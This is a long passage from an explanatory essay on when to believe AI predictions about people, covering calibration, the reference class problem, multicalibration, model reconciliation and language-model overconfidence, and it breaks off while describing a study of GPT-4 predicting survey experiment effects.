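# Should People Believe AI Predictions About Human Desires and Behaviour?

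## What it is to believe an AI's prediction about a person

An artificial intelligence (AI) system's prediction about a person is a statement, computed from data, about what that person will do, say or want. Courts, hospitals, schools, lenders and employers use such predictions to decide whom to release, treat, help, lend to or hire. Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, report that over 60% of the US population lives in places where judges consult risk scores about release before trial. Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023), in *Against Predictive Optimization*, reviewed 387 reports, articles and web pages and compiled 47 examples of systems whose predictions about individuals' futures are used to make decisions about them. Newer systems use language models, the technology behind chatbots, and will make predictions about almost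 any person and any choice. When to believe a prediction is partly a question of statistics and partly one of epistemology, the philosophical study of knowledge and justified belief.

Suppose Ruth, an engineer, is offered a job in Oslo. A friend enters what he knows about her into an AI system, which gives an 80% probability that she will accept. Believing this prediction means having a credence, or degree of belief between 0 and 1, of 0.8 that she will accept, rather than being sure that she will. A refusal would not prove the figure wrong, since an 80% chance of acceptance leaves a 20% chance of refusal. Finding fault with the figure requires a track record, which is a set of the system's past predictions scored against known outcomes.

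### Four objects of prediction

The friend asked about one person's act, but answers to questions about other things would have looked much the same on the screen.

| Object of the prediction | Example | What would check it |
|---|---|---|
| A share in a group | 40% of engineers with such an offer accept | A count of acceptances |
| The effect of an intervention | A housing allowance raises acceptances by 5 percentage points | A comparison of engineers with and without the allowance |
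| One person's act | Ruth will accept | What Ruth does |
| A person's desire | Ruth wants to live in Oslo | Disputed |

Predictions of shares and average effects are group predictions, because they describe populations, while predictions of what Ruth herself will do, say or want are individual predictions. Success at one kind is not in itself evidence of success at the other, mostly for simple arithmetic reasons.

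A system can correctly predict that 40% of people will accept an offer and still be wrong about how much a housing allowance would change that share. The effect of the allowance (the treatment effect) is the difference between the shares who accept with and without it, and the system has got only one of those right. A system can also predict the effect correctly when its figures for both shares are wrong, for example if both are ten points too high.

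We can learn little about any one person from an average effect. In the standard notation, which Liu and colleagues set out, each person has two potential outcomes, Y(1) with the intervention and Y(0) without it, and the effect on that person is Y(1) − Y(0). Nobody can observe both, since Ruth either gets the allowance or does not. An experiment that assigns the allowance at random can estimate the average of these differences, but an average of 5 points fits many patterns. The allowance might tip 5 engineers in 100 towards Oslo and put nobody off, or it might tip 15 and put off 10. We can't tell from the average whether it would tip Ruth towards Oslo or put her off.

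Predicting whether someone will act is also different from predicting how much an intervention would change their likelihood of acting. Suppose Ruth's chance of accepting is 80% without the allowance and 82% with it, while a colleague's is 30% without it and 55% with it. A good predictor of acceptances ranks Ruth first. But an employer who wants to fill posts and has only one allowance to give should offer it to the colleague, whose chance of accepting would rise by 25 percentage points, compared with 2 for Ruth.

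A system can correctly predict what share of a group will do something and still be poor at predicting what each person will do. Suppose 40 of 100 engineers will accept, and a system labels 40 of the 100 "accept" at random. Its predicted share is exactly right, but on average it labels only 52 engineers correctly (16 who accept and 36 who refuse). Predicting that everyone will refuse would label 60 correctly, even though it would miss the share by 40 points.

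Desires raise a different difficulty, because what a person does may not show what she wants. Ruth may accept because she has debts, though she has no wish to live in Oslo, or refuse because her father is ill, though she longs to go. A system with a perfect record on acceptances would have predicted her act in both cases, but anyone who inferred her desire from that prediction would have been misled. Wang and colleagues describe the general form of this error as a mismatch between the target, the recorded quantity that a model learns to predict, and the construct, the thing its users care about. *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms* (Coston, Kawakami and colleagues, 2022) connects such problems with the social scientists' notion of validity, which concerns whether a measure captures what it is supposed to measure. We can check a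 prediction about an act by waiting to see what the person does. How to check a claim about a desire depends on what a desire is, and philosophers disagree about that.

### Three kinds of system

What the 80% can tell us depends on how it was produced. In the oldest kind of system, a statistical model fitted to records, it comes from a table of past cases. Each row might describe an employee who was once offered a post abroad, listing age, children, languages, salary, and whether the employee accepted. Fitting the model means choosing a weight for each of the other columns so that the weighted sum, converted into a number between 0 and 1, comes as close as possible to the recorded outcomes. Liu and colleagues write the quantity that such a model estimates as R(x) = P(Y = 1 | X = x), the probability of the outcome Y among people whose recorded features X have the values x. The 80% is therefore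 about people whose records resemble Ruth's. It also reflects the circumstances in which those records were made. If the firm paid moving costs during those years and has since stopped, 80% will be too high. Critics of court risk scores use the term "zombie predictions" for scores that overstate the risk because the records predate a reform.

A recommender, the software that orders videos, products or job advertisements, learns from clicks. In a common design, it holds a list of numbers for each user and another for each item, multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. A higher sum means a click is more likely. Training adjusts the numbers so that the sums rise for items people clicked on and fall for items they passed over. A jobs site might then predict that Ruth will open nearly every advertisement from Norway that it shows her. This is a prediction about her clicks,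 and she might not accept a job there, since people click on many advertisements for jobs they would never take.

A language model has learned from a very large body of text to predict how a text continues. A user can describe a person and ask the model to answer as that person would. When the description consists of one real person's data, such as interviews or earlier survey answers, the result is called a digital twin. A stand-in for a survey participant, often built from a few demographic facts, is called a synthetic respondent. The friend could get his 80% by putting the question to Ruth's digital twin a hundred times and counting eighty acceptances, or by describing Ruth to the model and asking for a probability. *AI Behavioral Science* (Jackson, Mei and colleagues, 2025) draws a similar distinction for experiments, where researchers either simulate the participants in each condition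 or describe the design to the model and ask for the result. The two methods can give different answers. Eighty acceptances in a hundred runs measure how the model's answers vary, and it takes a track record to show that this variation is related to Ruth's chances of accepting.

Language models are attractive because they are cheap and can be applied to many situations. Jackson and colleagues put the price of an automated survey at a few hundred dollars and a simulated interview at pennies, and they cite studies in which well-prompted models reproduced survey answers and experimental results with high accuracy. The company Simile says it is developing a model that predicts "human behavior in any situation, at any scale". Stafford's newsletter article *Predicting human behaviour* quotes this claim and contrasts it with a 2026 talk by Dokyun Lee. Lee argues that a flexible model will reproduce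 whatever pattern its training data contain, so its success on situations it has seen, or on situations between them, does not show that it will succeed on new ones. Lee adds that no data exist to test the model on new situations. The first point is a good reason for caution about impressive demonstrations. The second goes too far, since testers can put questions to a model before the outcome exists and score the answers afterwards. Still, no finite set of tests could establish that a model predicts behaviour in "any situation".

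Models that answer in a person's voice are also limited because they directly predict what the person would say, not what the person would do. A reader pointed out in a comment on Stafford's article that what people say in surveys and focus groups already differs from what they do, and that simulated surveys and focus groups recreate this gap. Ruth's digital twin may correctly predict that she would answer "yes, I'd go" but be wrong about whether she signs the contract.

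### Believing, acting and trusting

What the friend should do depends on what is at stake as well as on whether he believes the 80%. Suppose he shares a flat with Ruth, and an advertisement for a new flatmate would cost him 50 euros while an empty room would cost him 500. Advertising is worth the money if his credence that she will leave is above 0.1, so he should advertise if he believes the 80%, and also if he thinks the system is far too confident and puts the chance at 0.2. Now suppose giving up the lease would save him 500 euros if Ruth leaves but cost him 5,000 if she stays. He would need a credence above 0.9 to give it up, so he should keep the flat even if he fully believes the prediction.

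Liu and colleagues make the same separation in their account of institutions, using one symbol for the outcome and another for the decision. They argue that a model may predict well without helping the people it concerns, because the benefit depends on what officials do with the prediction. In one large pilot study of a tool that recommended programmes for jobseekers, for example, caseworkers largely ignored the recommendations. So we cannot tell from people's conduct whether they believe a system, and showing that a prediction was sound is not enough to defend a decision based on it.

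Trust adds something to both. People rely on an alarm clock without trusting it the way they trust a friend, and when it fails they may be annoyed, but they have no reason to feel betrayed. Bell (2026), in *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, a thesis on how to treat AI systems in the theory of knowledge, notes that many philosophers regard trust as a relation between persons for this reason. Bell adds that AI systems, unlike humans, are not appropriate targets of disappointment or resentment. On this view, the friend can fully believe the figure and stake his rent on it without trusting the system. Trust also covers more than a single figure, since people who trust a source tend to accept what it supplies without checking each item. Guingrich, Mehta and Bhatt (2026), in *Belief Offloading in Human-AI Interaction*, use the term "belief offloading" for handing over to an AI system the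 work of forming and maintaining one's beliefs. Good grounds for believing one prediction about Ruth are not enough to justify belief offloading.

### Testimony or instrument reading

Philosophers disagree about whether an AI output such as "Ruth will probably accept" is more like the word of a well-informed acquaintance or a thermometer reading. The answer affects whether one should accept the prediction as it stands.

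The form of the output is a reason to treat it as testimony. A language model produces a claim that one can believe or doubt, whereas a thermometer shows a column of liquid that someone has to turn into a claim about the weather. Freiman (2024), in *AI-Testimony, Conversational AIs, and Our Anthropocentric Theory of Testimony*, proposes the term "AI-testimony" for such output. As Bell reports the definition, the output must state or imply a proposition, no human may be directly involved in producing it, and the recipient must experience it much as they would human testimony. The standard objection is that testifying requires an intention to communicate, and on most accounts present systems have no intentions. Bell accepts this, but holds that one can treat an AI system as if it were a testifier without believing that it is one, provided the features that matter for the question at hand have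 counterparts on both sides. Someone choosing between two human experts looks at their track records, their biases and whether other experts agree with them, because these bear on who is likely to be right, and they bear on it equally when the sources are machines. Treating the output as testimony also raises the question of who made the system and what they stand to gain, which hardly anyone asks about a thermometer. If the 80% came from a recruitment agency that earns a fee when Ruth signs, the friend ought to know.

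One argument for the instrument reading comes from *Taking It Not at Face Value* (Iizuka, 2024), which describes a household clock that its owner sets ten minutes fast. When it shows 1.55, the owner correctly concludes that the time is 1.45. The clock is always wrong but still informative, because its error is constant. A clock that is sometimes five minutes slow and sometimes four hours fast would be useless. Iizuka concludes that an instrument needs stability more than truth, and that the important distinction is in the user's attitude. Someone who takes an output at face value treats the source as a testifier, while someone who interprets it treats the source as an instrument. The same idea applies to probabilities. If the friend learns that only 60% of the people to whom this system gives an 80% chance of accepting go on to accept, he can read "80%" as 60% without losing any information.

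Treating an acquaintance this way would be insulting, as Iizuka observes, but treating software this way offends nobody. Users can ask it the same question in twenty slightly different wordings, and millions of them can share the quirks they find. But the twenty wordings may produce twenty different answers. Stafford reports Lee's point that slightly rephrasing a question, without changing what it asks, can reverse a language model's answer. When that happens, the system resembles the erratic clock, and no correction will help.

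Iizuka also works out what a user can gain by sifting outputs taken at face value. Let a be the proportion of the system's outputs that are true, and b the probability that the user correctly tells a true output from a false one. If the user believes only what passes this filter, the probability that a belief so formed is true is

ab / (ab + (1 − a)(1 − b)).

With a = 0.6 and b = 0.9 this comes to about 0.93, so a mediocre source can serve a discerning user well. But if the user is only guessing (b = 0.5), the result is just a, and his filtering adds nothing. He can often do better than guess on a question of fact, but to do so on a prediction about what Ruth will do next month, he has to know something relevant about her, and then much of the credit for the improvement is his.

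Both sides of the dispute can be partly right. *AI, Experts, and Epistemic Authority* (Majszak and Sartori, 2026) holds that an AI can be both a scientific instrument and an expert, while *Experts or Authorities?* (2024) denies that high predictive accuracy makes a system a genuine expert. For deciding how confident to be in a prediction about Ruth, it is better to treat the AI as an instrument, because we can check how well its figures have matched events and correct them if necessary. Comparing its predictions to testimony is useful when we ask who built the system and why.

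### An argument for adopting the system's figure

The conditions in the following argument are together sufficient for the friend to adopt the 80% figure without correcting it.

1. The system is right about cases of some kind as often as its stated probabilities imply.
2. This case is of that kind.
3. There is a fact for the prediction to match, and the system's testers checked its predictions against that fact and not against a stand-in.
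4. Giving the prediction does not change the fact.
5. One has no evidence that the system lacks.

Therefore one should adopt the system's probability as one's own credence.

If about 80% of the people who receive this figure accept, Ruth is among those who receive it, and the friend knows nothing else that sets her apart, then the friend has no reason to hold any credence other than 0.8 that she will accept. This conclusion covers only what the friend should believe, not what to do about the flat.

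Premise 1 fails when the stated probabilities are more extreme than the results justify, and the developer's own figures may not reveal this. Wang and colleagues describe a hospital tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. Its maker claimed a score between 0.76 and 0.83 for distinguishing patients who would develop sepsis from those who would not, where 0.5 is chance, but an outside study found 0.63. The tool therefore fell short of its maker's claim even on ranking patients by risk, which is less than premise 1 requires.

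A system can satisfy premise 1 where its makers tested it but fail premise 2 elsewhere. The court tool that Wang and colleagues discuss drew on 1.5 million cases from 300 US jurisdictions. In some places that adopted it, violent reoffending was less than a tenth as common as in those data, so the tool's thresholds led courts to detain too many people. Predictions about a single person are also harder because each person belongs to many groups at once. Ruth is an engineer, an only child and someone who has turned down two jobs abroad, and the acceptance rate may differ between these groups.

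Premise 3 fails when the records contain something other than what one wants to know. For example, one widely sold health tool was meant to find patients who needed care, but it predicted their costs, which are low for people who have trouble getting care. The premise would fail more fundamentally if Ruth had no settled wish about Oslo for a prediction to match.

Premise 4 fails if Ruth hears that a machine has predicted her behaviour and refuses out of pride, or if people change the outcome by acting on the forecast. Wang and colleagues note that when a court sets a higher bail because it expects a defendant to reoffend, it can make reoffending more likely.

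Premise 5 becomes false once Ruth mentions over dinner that she has written to decline. This matters for a dispute about authority that *Epistemic Deference to AI* (Lange, 2025) discusses. Some philosophers hold that the verdict of a superior source should replace one's own reasons, because mixing in weaker evidence lowers accuracy. Lange holds that one should add the verdict to those reasons. The two views recommend different credences only when one has information that the system lacks, so they agree when premise 5 is true.

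Lange also lists grounds for withholding deference: the question lies outside the system's tested domain, there are signs of bias or recurring error, an equally reliable authority disagrees, or one has evidence the system probably did not consider. These correspond to failures of premises 1, 2 and 5, with the other authority's disagreement counting as evidence of one's own. None of them corresponds to a failure of premise 3 or 4. This omission does little harm in medical diagnosis, one of Lange's main examples, because a tumour is either on the scan or not, whatever the software reports. But a person's choice can depend on what the system predicts, and a person may not yet have formed the desire being predicted.

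## Calibration: what a stated probability promises

The argument for adopting a system's figure began with the premise that the system is right as often as its stated probabilities imply. Statisticians call this property calibration. A predictor is calibrated if, among the cases to which it assigns a probability p, a share p happen. Cruz, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2024), in *Evaluating language models as risk scores*, write the condition as

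P(Y = 1 | f(X) = r) = r, for every probability r that the predictor uses.

Here X is the information about a person, f(X) is the probability the predictor assigns, and Y is 1 if the event happens and 0 otherwise. The condition holds or fails for a whole population, so a predictor that is calibrated for residents of the United States may be badly calibrated for Norwegians.

### Scoring three predictors

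Suppose 200 of 1,000 people will move house next year. Predictor A gives everyone a 20% chance of moving. Predictor B gives 800 people a 5% chance, and 40 of them move. It gives the other 200 an 80% chance, and 160 of them move. Predictor C uses the same two groups as B but gives them chances of 0% and 100%.

A is calibrated, since 20% of the people it gives a 20% chance of moving do move. As Cruz and colleagues point out, assigning everyone the average rate always satisfies the definition. But a removal firm could not use A to decide who should get a brochure. B is also calibrated, and the firm could use it for this. C is not calibrated, because one in five of the people it rates as certain to move don't move.

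Counting correct answers would not reveal this. C is right about 920 of the 1,000 people, and so is B if we read any figure above 50% as "will move". *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026), which scores language models on questions from prediction markets, gives the example of two models that assign 0.55 and 0.95 to the same event. Both models predict that the event will happen, but with very different confidence.

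The Brier score takes confidence into account. It is the mean squared gap between the probability and the outcome, so lower is better. For A, each of the 200 people who move contributes 0.8² = 0.64 and each of the 800 who stay contributes 0.2² = 0.04, which averages to 0.16. The score can be split into three parts:

Brier score = calibration error − resolution + base-rate uncertainty.

To get the calibration error, we take each group of people with the same stated probability, square the gap between that probability and the share of the group who moved, and average over everyone. We calculate resolution the same way, but use the gap between each group's share and the overall rate of 20%. Resolution measures how well the predictor separates people who move from people who stay. Base-rate uncertainty is the overall share of people who moved times the share who stayed, here 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16,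 and is the same for every predictor.

| Predictor | Calibration error | Resolution | Base-rate uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| B | 0 | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.07 |
| C | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.08 |

C contains all the information that B does and scores worse only because its stated probabilities are wrong. Anyone who has C's track record can turn it into B by reading 0% as 5% and 100% as 80%. Relabelling cannot improve A, which needs more information about the people. C scores only 0.01 worse than B, but its errors can have serious practical effects. If a landlord promises 200 flats to new tenants because C gives a 100% chance that each current tenant will leave, 40 of the flats will still be occupied.

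A Brier score means little without the base rate. If only 5% of people moved, assigning 5% to everyone would score 0.0475, so a predictor that scored 0.07 would be less accurate than that constant guess. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* therefore compares each model with the base rate. It also warns that a change in the average score may not reflect a change in calibration, since the questions may have become easier.

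The Brier score also rewards honesty. Someone whose credence is p but who states q should expect a penalty of

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (p − q)²,

which is smallest when q equals p. Counting correct answers gives no such incentive, since a forecaster with a credence of 0.6 loses nothing by claiming to be certain.

### Errors that cancel between groups

A predictor can be calibrated overall when its probabilities are too high for some people and too low for others, because the errors can cancel out. Suppose half of the 200 people to whom B assigns 80% are under 30. If 95 of the younger people and 65 of the older ones move, the total is still 160 out of 200, but 80% is 15 percentage points too low for the younger group and 15 points too high for the older group.

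Cruz and colleagues found errors of this kind when they asked language models to estimate, from census records, the chance that a person earned over $50,000. Mixtral 8x22B gave Black people scores that were on average 0.17 lower than those of Asian people with the same true chance of a high income. For Yi 34B, the difference was 0.13. These were the two worst cases among 17 models, and most of the others showed noticeably smaller differences.

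The remedy is multicalibration, which Hébert-Johnson and colleagues introduced in 2018. In *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale*, Roth and Tolbert (2025) call a model consistent with a group if its average prediction for the group is within a small tolerance of the share of the group for whom the event happens. A model is multicalibrated if it is consistent with every group on a chosen list. The groups may overlap, and the model's own predictions may help define them, as in "people under 30 to whom the model assigns 80%".

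We can achieve this by finding a group on the list whose average prediction is off and shifting every prediction in that group by the size of the error. Each shift makes the model more accurate, lowering its Brier score by the group's share of the population times the squared error. In the example, correcting both age groups lowers B's score by 2 × 0.1 × 0.15², from 0.07 to 0.0655. The corrections must eventually end because the score cannot fall below zero.

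The amount of data needed grows slowly with the number of groups but quickly as the smallest group gets rarer, so nobody can check a group of three people. *Does calibration mean what they say it means* (2024) raises a more basic objection. People often defend calibration within groups by saying that it makes a score mean the same thing whoever receives it. But to know that, we would have to know that we had put these individuals in the right groups, and then we would not need calibration to tell us what a score means. Multicalibration is still useful for finding errors, since a model that is 15 points off for people under 30 needs correcting whatever the right groups are, but passing the test does not show that the figure is right for a particular person.

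### Two calibrated figures for one person

Ruth, the engineer with the offer from Oslo, has already turned down two jobs abroad. Suppose we fit two models to records of 800 earlier offers. The first uses only the person's occupation, and the second uses only whether the person had refused such an offer before.

| Group | Offers | Accepted | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineers who had refused before | 100 | 50 (50%) | 80% | 30% |
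| Engineers who had not | 400 | 350 (87.5%) | 80% | 80% |
| Others who had refused before | 200 | 40 (20%) | 30% | 30% |
| Others who had not | 100 | 50 (50%) | 30% | 80% |

Both models are calibrated. Of the 500 engineers, 400 accepted, and of the 300 people who had refused before, 90 accepted. Both models have a Brier score of 0.179, but the first gives Ruth an 80% chance of accepting and the second gives her 30%.

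A probability for one case comes from a group of similar cases (the reference class), and every person belongs to many such groups. Philosophers call the difficulty of choosing among them the reference class problem. Buchholz (2023), in *The Deep Neural Network Approach to the Reference Class Problem*, describes a trial in which a man's sentence depended on the choice. In 1991 officers at New York's Kennedy airport caught Charles Shonubi with 427.7 grams of heroin. He had made seven earlier trips, and the sentencing rules required an estimate of the total he had smuggled. The estimate drew on the amounts found on 117 other Nigerian smugglers at the same airport. It could equally have drawn on all smugglers at that airport, Nigerian smugglers at any airport, or even Shonubi's fellow toll collectors at the George Washington Bridge, and each class would have given a different amount.

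The philosopher Hans Reichenbach advised using the narrowest class for which there are reliable statistics. Going by the table, Ruth's class would be engineers who had refused before, which gives 50%. But she is also an only child and may speak Norwegian. Each added fact shrinks the class until Ruth is its only member and there are no past cases to count. If we stop earlier, several classes may be equally good candidates, such as engineers who speak Norwegian and only children who have refused before, neither of which contains the other.

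This is why Roth and Tolbert hold that data cannot solve the problem for one individual. Data provide rates for groups large enough to count, and the members of any such group differ from Ruth in some respects. Someone has to choose which differences to ignore, and finite data do not in general settle that choice. A theory of why people accept jobs abroad might help, but it too would have to be tested on groups. Roth and Tolbert take no position on whether Ruth has a true probability of her own, but they argue that nobody could measure it directly even if she did.

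Buchholz is more optimistic, arguing that large neural networks can avoid the problem in some settings. They use very many features, which makes the class narrow, and train on very many cases, which keeps the statistics reliable. They can also fit the training cases perfectly and still predict new ones well. Roth and Tolbert reply that equally accurate networks often give different predictions for the same people. This is a good objection to the idea that a network finds the one right probability for Ruth. But a network may still predict people more accurately, on the whole, than a model that uses only one or two facts about them.

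*A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) denies that there is a problem. It argues that different methods may be calibrated on different sets of cases, so people can choose one that is calibrated on the sets they care about. This is sound advice for an insurer with thousands of customers, but the friend cares about a set with one member. Only a prediction of 0% or 100% can be calibrated on that set, and he would have to know what Ruth will do to choose between them.

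### Using disagreement to correct models

The problem is easier to manage when models make predictions about many people. Roth and Tolbert show that a hospital or a court need not be left with several equally good models that disagree about large numbers of people, because it can use the disagreement to find a group on which at least one of the models is wrong.

We can follow their procedure in the table. We first find the people for whom the two models' figures differ by more than some tolerance, say 20 points, then separate those for whom the first model's figure is higher from those for whom the second's is higher. The first set is the 100 engineers who had refused before, for whom the models gave 80% and 30%. Whatever share of them accepted, at least one model must be off by 25 points or more. The records show that 50% accepted, so the first model was 30 points too high and the second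 was 20 points too low. We therefore change both figures to 50%. The same correction applies to the 100 people in the last row. The two models' figures now agree for all 800 people, and each model's Brier score has fallen from 0.179 to 0.163.

Two models can agree on a probability that is wrong. Both models still give engineers who had not refused before an 80% chance of accepting, although 87.5% of them accepted. The 80% figure was calibrated only while it also covered the engineers who had refused, so it now needs correcting too. Checking each model's remaining groups in this way lowers the score to 0.157.

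In 2023, Roth, Tolbert and Scott Weinstein published the general result, a theorem about a procedure called Reconcile. Given any two models and enough fresh data, it produces two models that are at least as accurate as the originals and almost agree about almost everyone. Each round of correction lowers one model's Brier score by at least a fixed amount, so the number of rounds is limited. Roth and Tolbert give an example in which the original models have Brier scores of at most 0.1. The procedure would need on the order of 800 rounds and 34,000 cases to give 95% confidence that the final models agree to within 5 points on 95% of people. These numbers do not grow with the number of facts recorded about each person.

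The procedure is much faster in practice. In *Reconciling Predictive Multiplicity in Practice*, Behzad, Casacuberta and colleagues (2025) ran it 4,517 times on data about people, including whether they would reoffend, what they earned and whether they had changed address in the past year. Each run used a pair of models with similar scores whose predictions differed by more than 20 points for at least 5% of people. Every run ended within seven rounds, and the disagreement fell to zero in nearly all of them. But when the researchers merged a larger set of models two at a time, the order affected the result. On one income dataset, the final squared error was 0.146 with one order and 0.155 with another, so some people's final predictions depended on an arbitrary choice of order.

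If the friend has only the first model's figure for Ruth and knows nothing else about her, he should adopt it. Once he also learns that the second model gives her 30%, he knows that she is in both groups, and neither figure describes people who are in both. He should find out how often people with both figures accept. If the records include enough of these people to show a rate, that rate should replace both figures. If there are too few, the records do not determine a single credence, and he should treat a range of figures as reasonable unless he has other evidence about what moves people like Ruth. Reconciling the models first would improve his chances of having a good figure, but the theorem allows the models to still disagree about a few people, and Ruth may be one of them.

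### Whether language models' stated confidence is calibrated

A statistical model fitted to records is usually close to calibrated on similar records, because fitting penalises probabilities that do not match the observed frequencies. A chatbot's stated probabilities carry no such assurance. After a base model has learned to predict text, developers train it further to follow instructions and give answers that people rate as helpful, which is known as instruction tuning. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that instruction tuning pushes stated confidence further towards certainty.

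Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, measured the effect on six open models, using multiple-choice exam questions from 57 subjects. They grouped answers into ten bands of confidence and averaged the gap between confidence and the share correct (predictor C would score 8 points, and A and B zero). Instruction tuning raised accuracy by 3.7 percentage points on average but widened the gap by 13.1 points, and putting the question in chat format widened it by another 2.7. The tuned models were also worse calibrated when asked to state their confidence as a percentage. For the larger Llama 3.1 model, the gap in stated percentages was 17 points before tuning and 41 points after tuning in chat format. The models were also more confident in an answer presented as their own than in the same answer presented as the user's.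 Their stated percentages were 18 points higher on average for answers presented as their own.

The exam evidence is more encouraging in *Alvorada-Bench* (2025), a test built from Brazilian university entrance exams. Answers that models gave with high confidence were right more than 90% of the time, and accuracy fell steadily as stated uncertainty rose. The models' stated confidence therefore helped distinguish right answers from wrong ones. The results are weaker evidence of calibration, because a model that claims certainty and is right 91% of the time is still overconfident.

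A model that knows enough can be both certain and calibrated on exam questions, because each has a correct answer. Predictions about people are different because two people with identical census records may have different incomes, and a calibrated model that sees only the records has to assign some probability to each income. Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues (2025), in *Survey Response Generation*, found such cases among real American voters, including a strong Democrat in California who voted for Trump in 2016 and an extremely conservative Republican in Texas who voted for Clinton.

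For questions about people, a model's calibration depends heavily on how the question is asked. Cruz and colleagues first presented the income question as a choice between two options and read off the probability the model assigned to each. Base models' probabilities were too close to 50%, while tuned models' were too close to 0% or 100%. Most tuned models improved when asked to state the probability as a number. For GPT-4o mini, the average gap fell from 24 points to 5, though it ranked people slightly less well. Tuning made stated percentages worse in the exam results, but those percentages expressed the model's confidence in an answer. The income question asks how common something is among people of a certain description, which texts often report.

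Asking for a probability also seems to work better than counting a digital twin's answers. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) had GPT-4o, a model from 2024, answer opinion questions as people with various demographic profiles. They ran each combination of profile and question 50 times, and for 57% of the combinations the model gave the same answer every time. A hundred runs of Ruth's twin might therefore produce a hundred acceptances even if the model, when asked, would put her chance at 70%. When the researchers asked the model directly for the distribution of answers in the population, the share of answers that would have to change to match the real survey fell from 46% to 22%. Ahnert and colleagues, who generated 32 million simulated survey answers with ten open models, also matched subgroups best overall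 when they asked for a probability for every option.

Instruction tuning contributes to this collapse into a single answer. In one family of models whose developers released every training stage, Jang and colleagues found that the error in reproducing a specified distribution grew with each stage after the first, from 0.24 to 0.44. Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025) compared 13 base models with their tuned versions in *SimBench*, which tests how well models predict the answers of groups of people. Tuning improved predictions on questions where most people agreed and worsened them where people were most divided. Their explanation is that a base model is penalised for neglecting any answer people give, whereas tuning rewards a model for settling on the one answer that raters like best. Settling on one answer is usually appropriate for a helpful assistant, but not for predicting divided opinion.

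Developers can train models to be less overconfident. *CALIBER* (2026) describes methods that reward a model both for a correct answer and for a low Brier score on its stated confidence, so that it is rewarded most for stating its confidence honestly. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) found that after training for calibration, models stated low confidence in most of the answers they still got wrong, and their reasoning accuracy did not fall. Models may already contain the information needed for calibration. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* found a well-calibrated signal of accuracy in models' internal activity that was almost unrelated to the confidence they stated. Adjusting the stated confidence to follow that signal greatly reduced its error. These results mostly concern questions with known answers, so they do not yet show that the same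 training would calibrate predictions about what people will do.

Most of these models are older than the best ones available at the end of 2026, but newer models are not necessarily well calibrated. In *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents* (2026), four leading systems made similar predictions about 104 football matches but differed sharply in calibration. Cruz and colleagues found a well-calibrated model for each of their five census tasks, but it was not always the same model. They conclude that checking a model's calibration will probably always require some data on real outcomes. The friend would need the outcomes of past offers to which the system had assigned about 80%. With 100 such offers, chance alone would typically move the share of predictions that came true by about 4 points in either direction, so he could tell whether "80%" meant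 60%, but not whether it meant 75%.

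## The record on groups: polls, experiments and forecasting contests

The friend is unlikely to find a hundred scored predictions on offers like Ruth's, but researchers who test predictions about groups can compare a model's figures with thousands of survey answers or hundreds of experimental results. Several large tests of this kind appeared in 2026. How much we can learn from such a test about new predictions depends partly on how the testers ran it.

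### What makes a track record evidence

A track record is evidence that a system predicts well only if a poor predictor would be unlikely to achieve the same record. The system must not have had access to the outcomes when it made its predictions. Whoever compiled the record must not have picked cases because the system did well on them. There must be enough cases to make luck an unlikely explanation, and the testers must have chosen the scoring method before they saw the results.

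Picking the best performer from many systems can make a worthless one look good. Suppose 100 bots each answer six yes-or-no questions by tossing a coin. On average, one or two will get all six right, and a company could truthfully advertise a bot with a perfect record. On six new questions, that bot would probably get about three right. Testers can avoid this by choosing the best bots on one set of questions and scoring them on another.

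Small samples can mislead even without selection. ForecastBench is a public test that compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with outstanding records at predicting world events. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* (2026) reports that four Google DeepMind models ranked above the median superforecaster on the test's preliminary leaderboard in March 2026, but only one still did in April, after more questions had been settled. Good Judgment has an interest in the comparison because it sells superforecasters' predictions, but we would expect such a reversal when scores rest on few questions.

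The choice of measure matters because the same predictions can do very well on one and poorly on another. If three messages raise support for a policy by 1, 2 and 4 points and a model predicts 2, 4 and 8, the predictions correlate perfectly with the results, but each is double the actual effect. A developer who chose the measure after seeing the results could report the correlation and leave out the error in size.

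### Leakage

It is hard to be sure that a language model was not trained on the outcomes it is tested on. Training data include research papers, news stories and poll reports, so a model that seems to predict a published experiment may be reproducing the reported result. Leakage is the presence of test answers, or close copies of them, in a model's training data.

To check whether a model is relying on memory, researchers usually compare its scores on results published before and after its training cutoff, the date its training data end. Suppose a model remembers the outcomes of 60 out of 100 experiments published before the cutoff and guesses the direction of the other 40 at random. It will get about 80 right, but only about 50 out of 100 for experiments published after the cutoff. A model that does not rely on memory should score about as well on both sets.

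This check has weaknesses. Results often circulate in drafts and talks before publication, so some "later" results may also have leaked into the training data. The score may also drop for reasons other than leakage, for example because the later experiments concern newer topics. And a model with a more recent cutoff can do better on past events even if its training data doesn't include their outcomes. FutureSearch, a company that builds forecasting systems, compared models whose cutoffs ran from June 2025 to May 2026, and warns that a model trained closer to the events has more of the period's news in its training data, which can make its searches more targeted.

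Web access creates another problem, since a model asked to "forecast" a past election can look up the winner. Developers who rerun their systems on past events therefore give them snapshots of older data. Asking about future events is safer, as the forecasting platform Metaculus (2026) does in its AI benchmark, but testers then have to wait for the answers.

### Predicting the results of experiments

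In a study published in *Nature* in 2026, Ashwini Ashokkumar and colleagues tested whether GPT-4 could predict treatment effects. They collected 70 survey experiments on nationally representative samples of Americans, with 119,330 participants and 469 effects. The original researchers had preregistered every experiment, recording their plans before collecting data. Ashokkumar and colleagues described hypothetical Americans to GPT-4, gave it the text that participants had seen in one condition of an experiment, and asked how such people would respond. The predicted effect was the difference between the simulated responses in two conditions.

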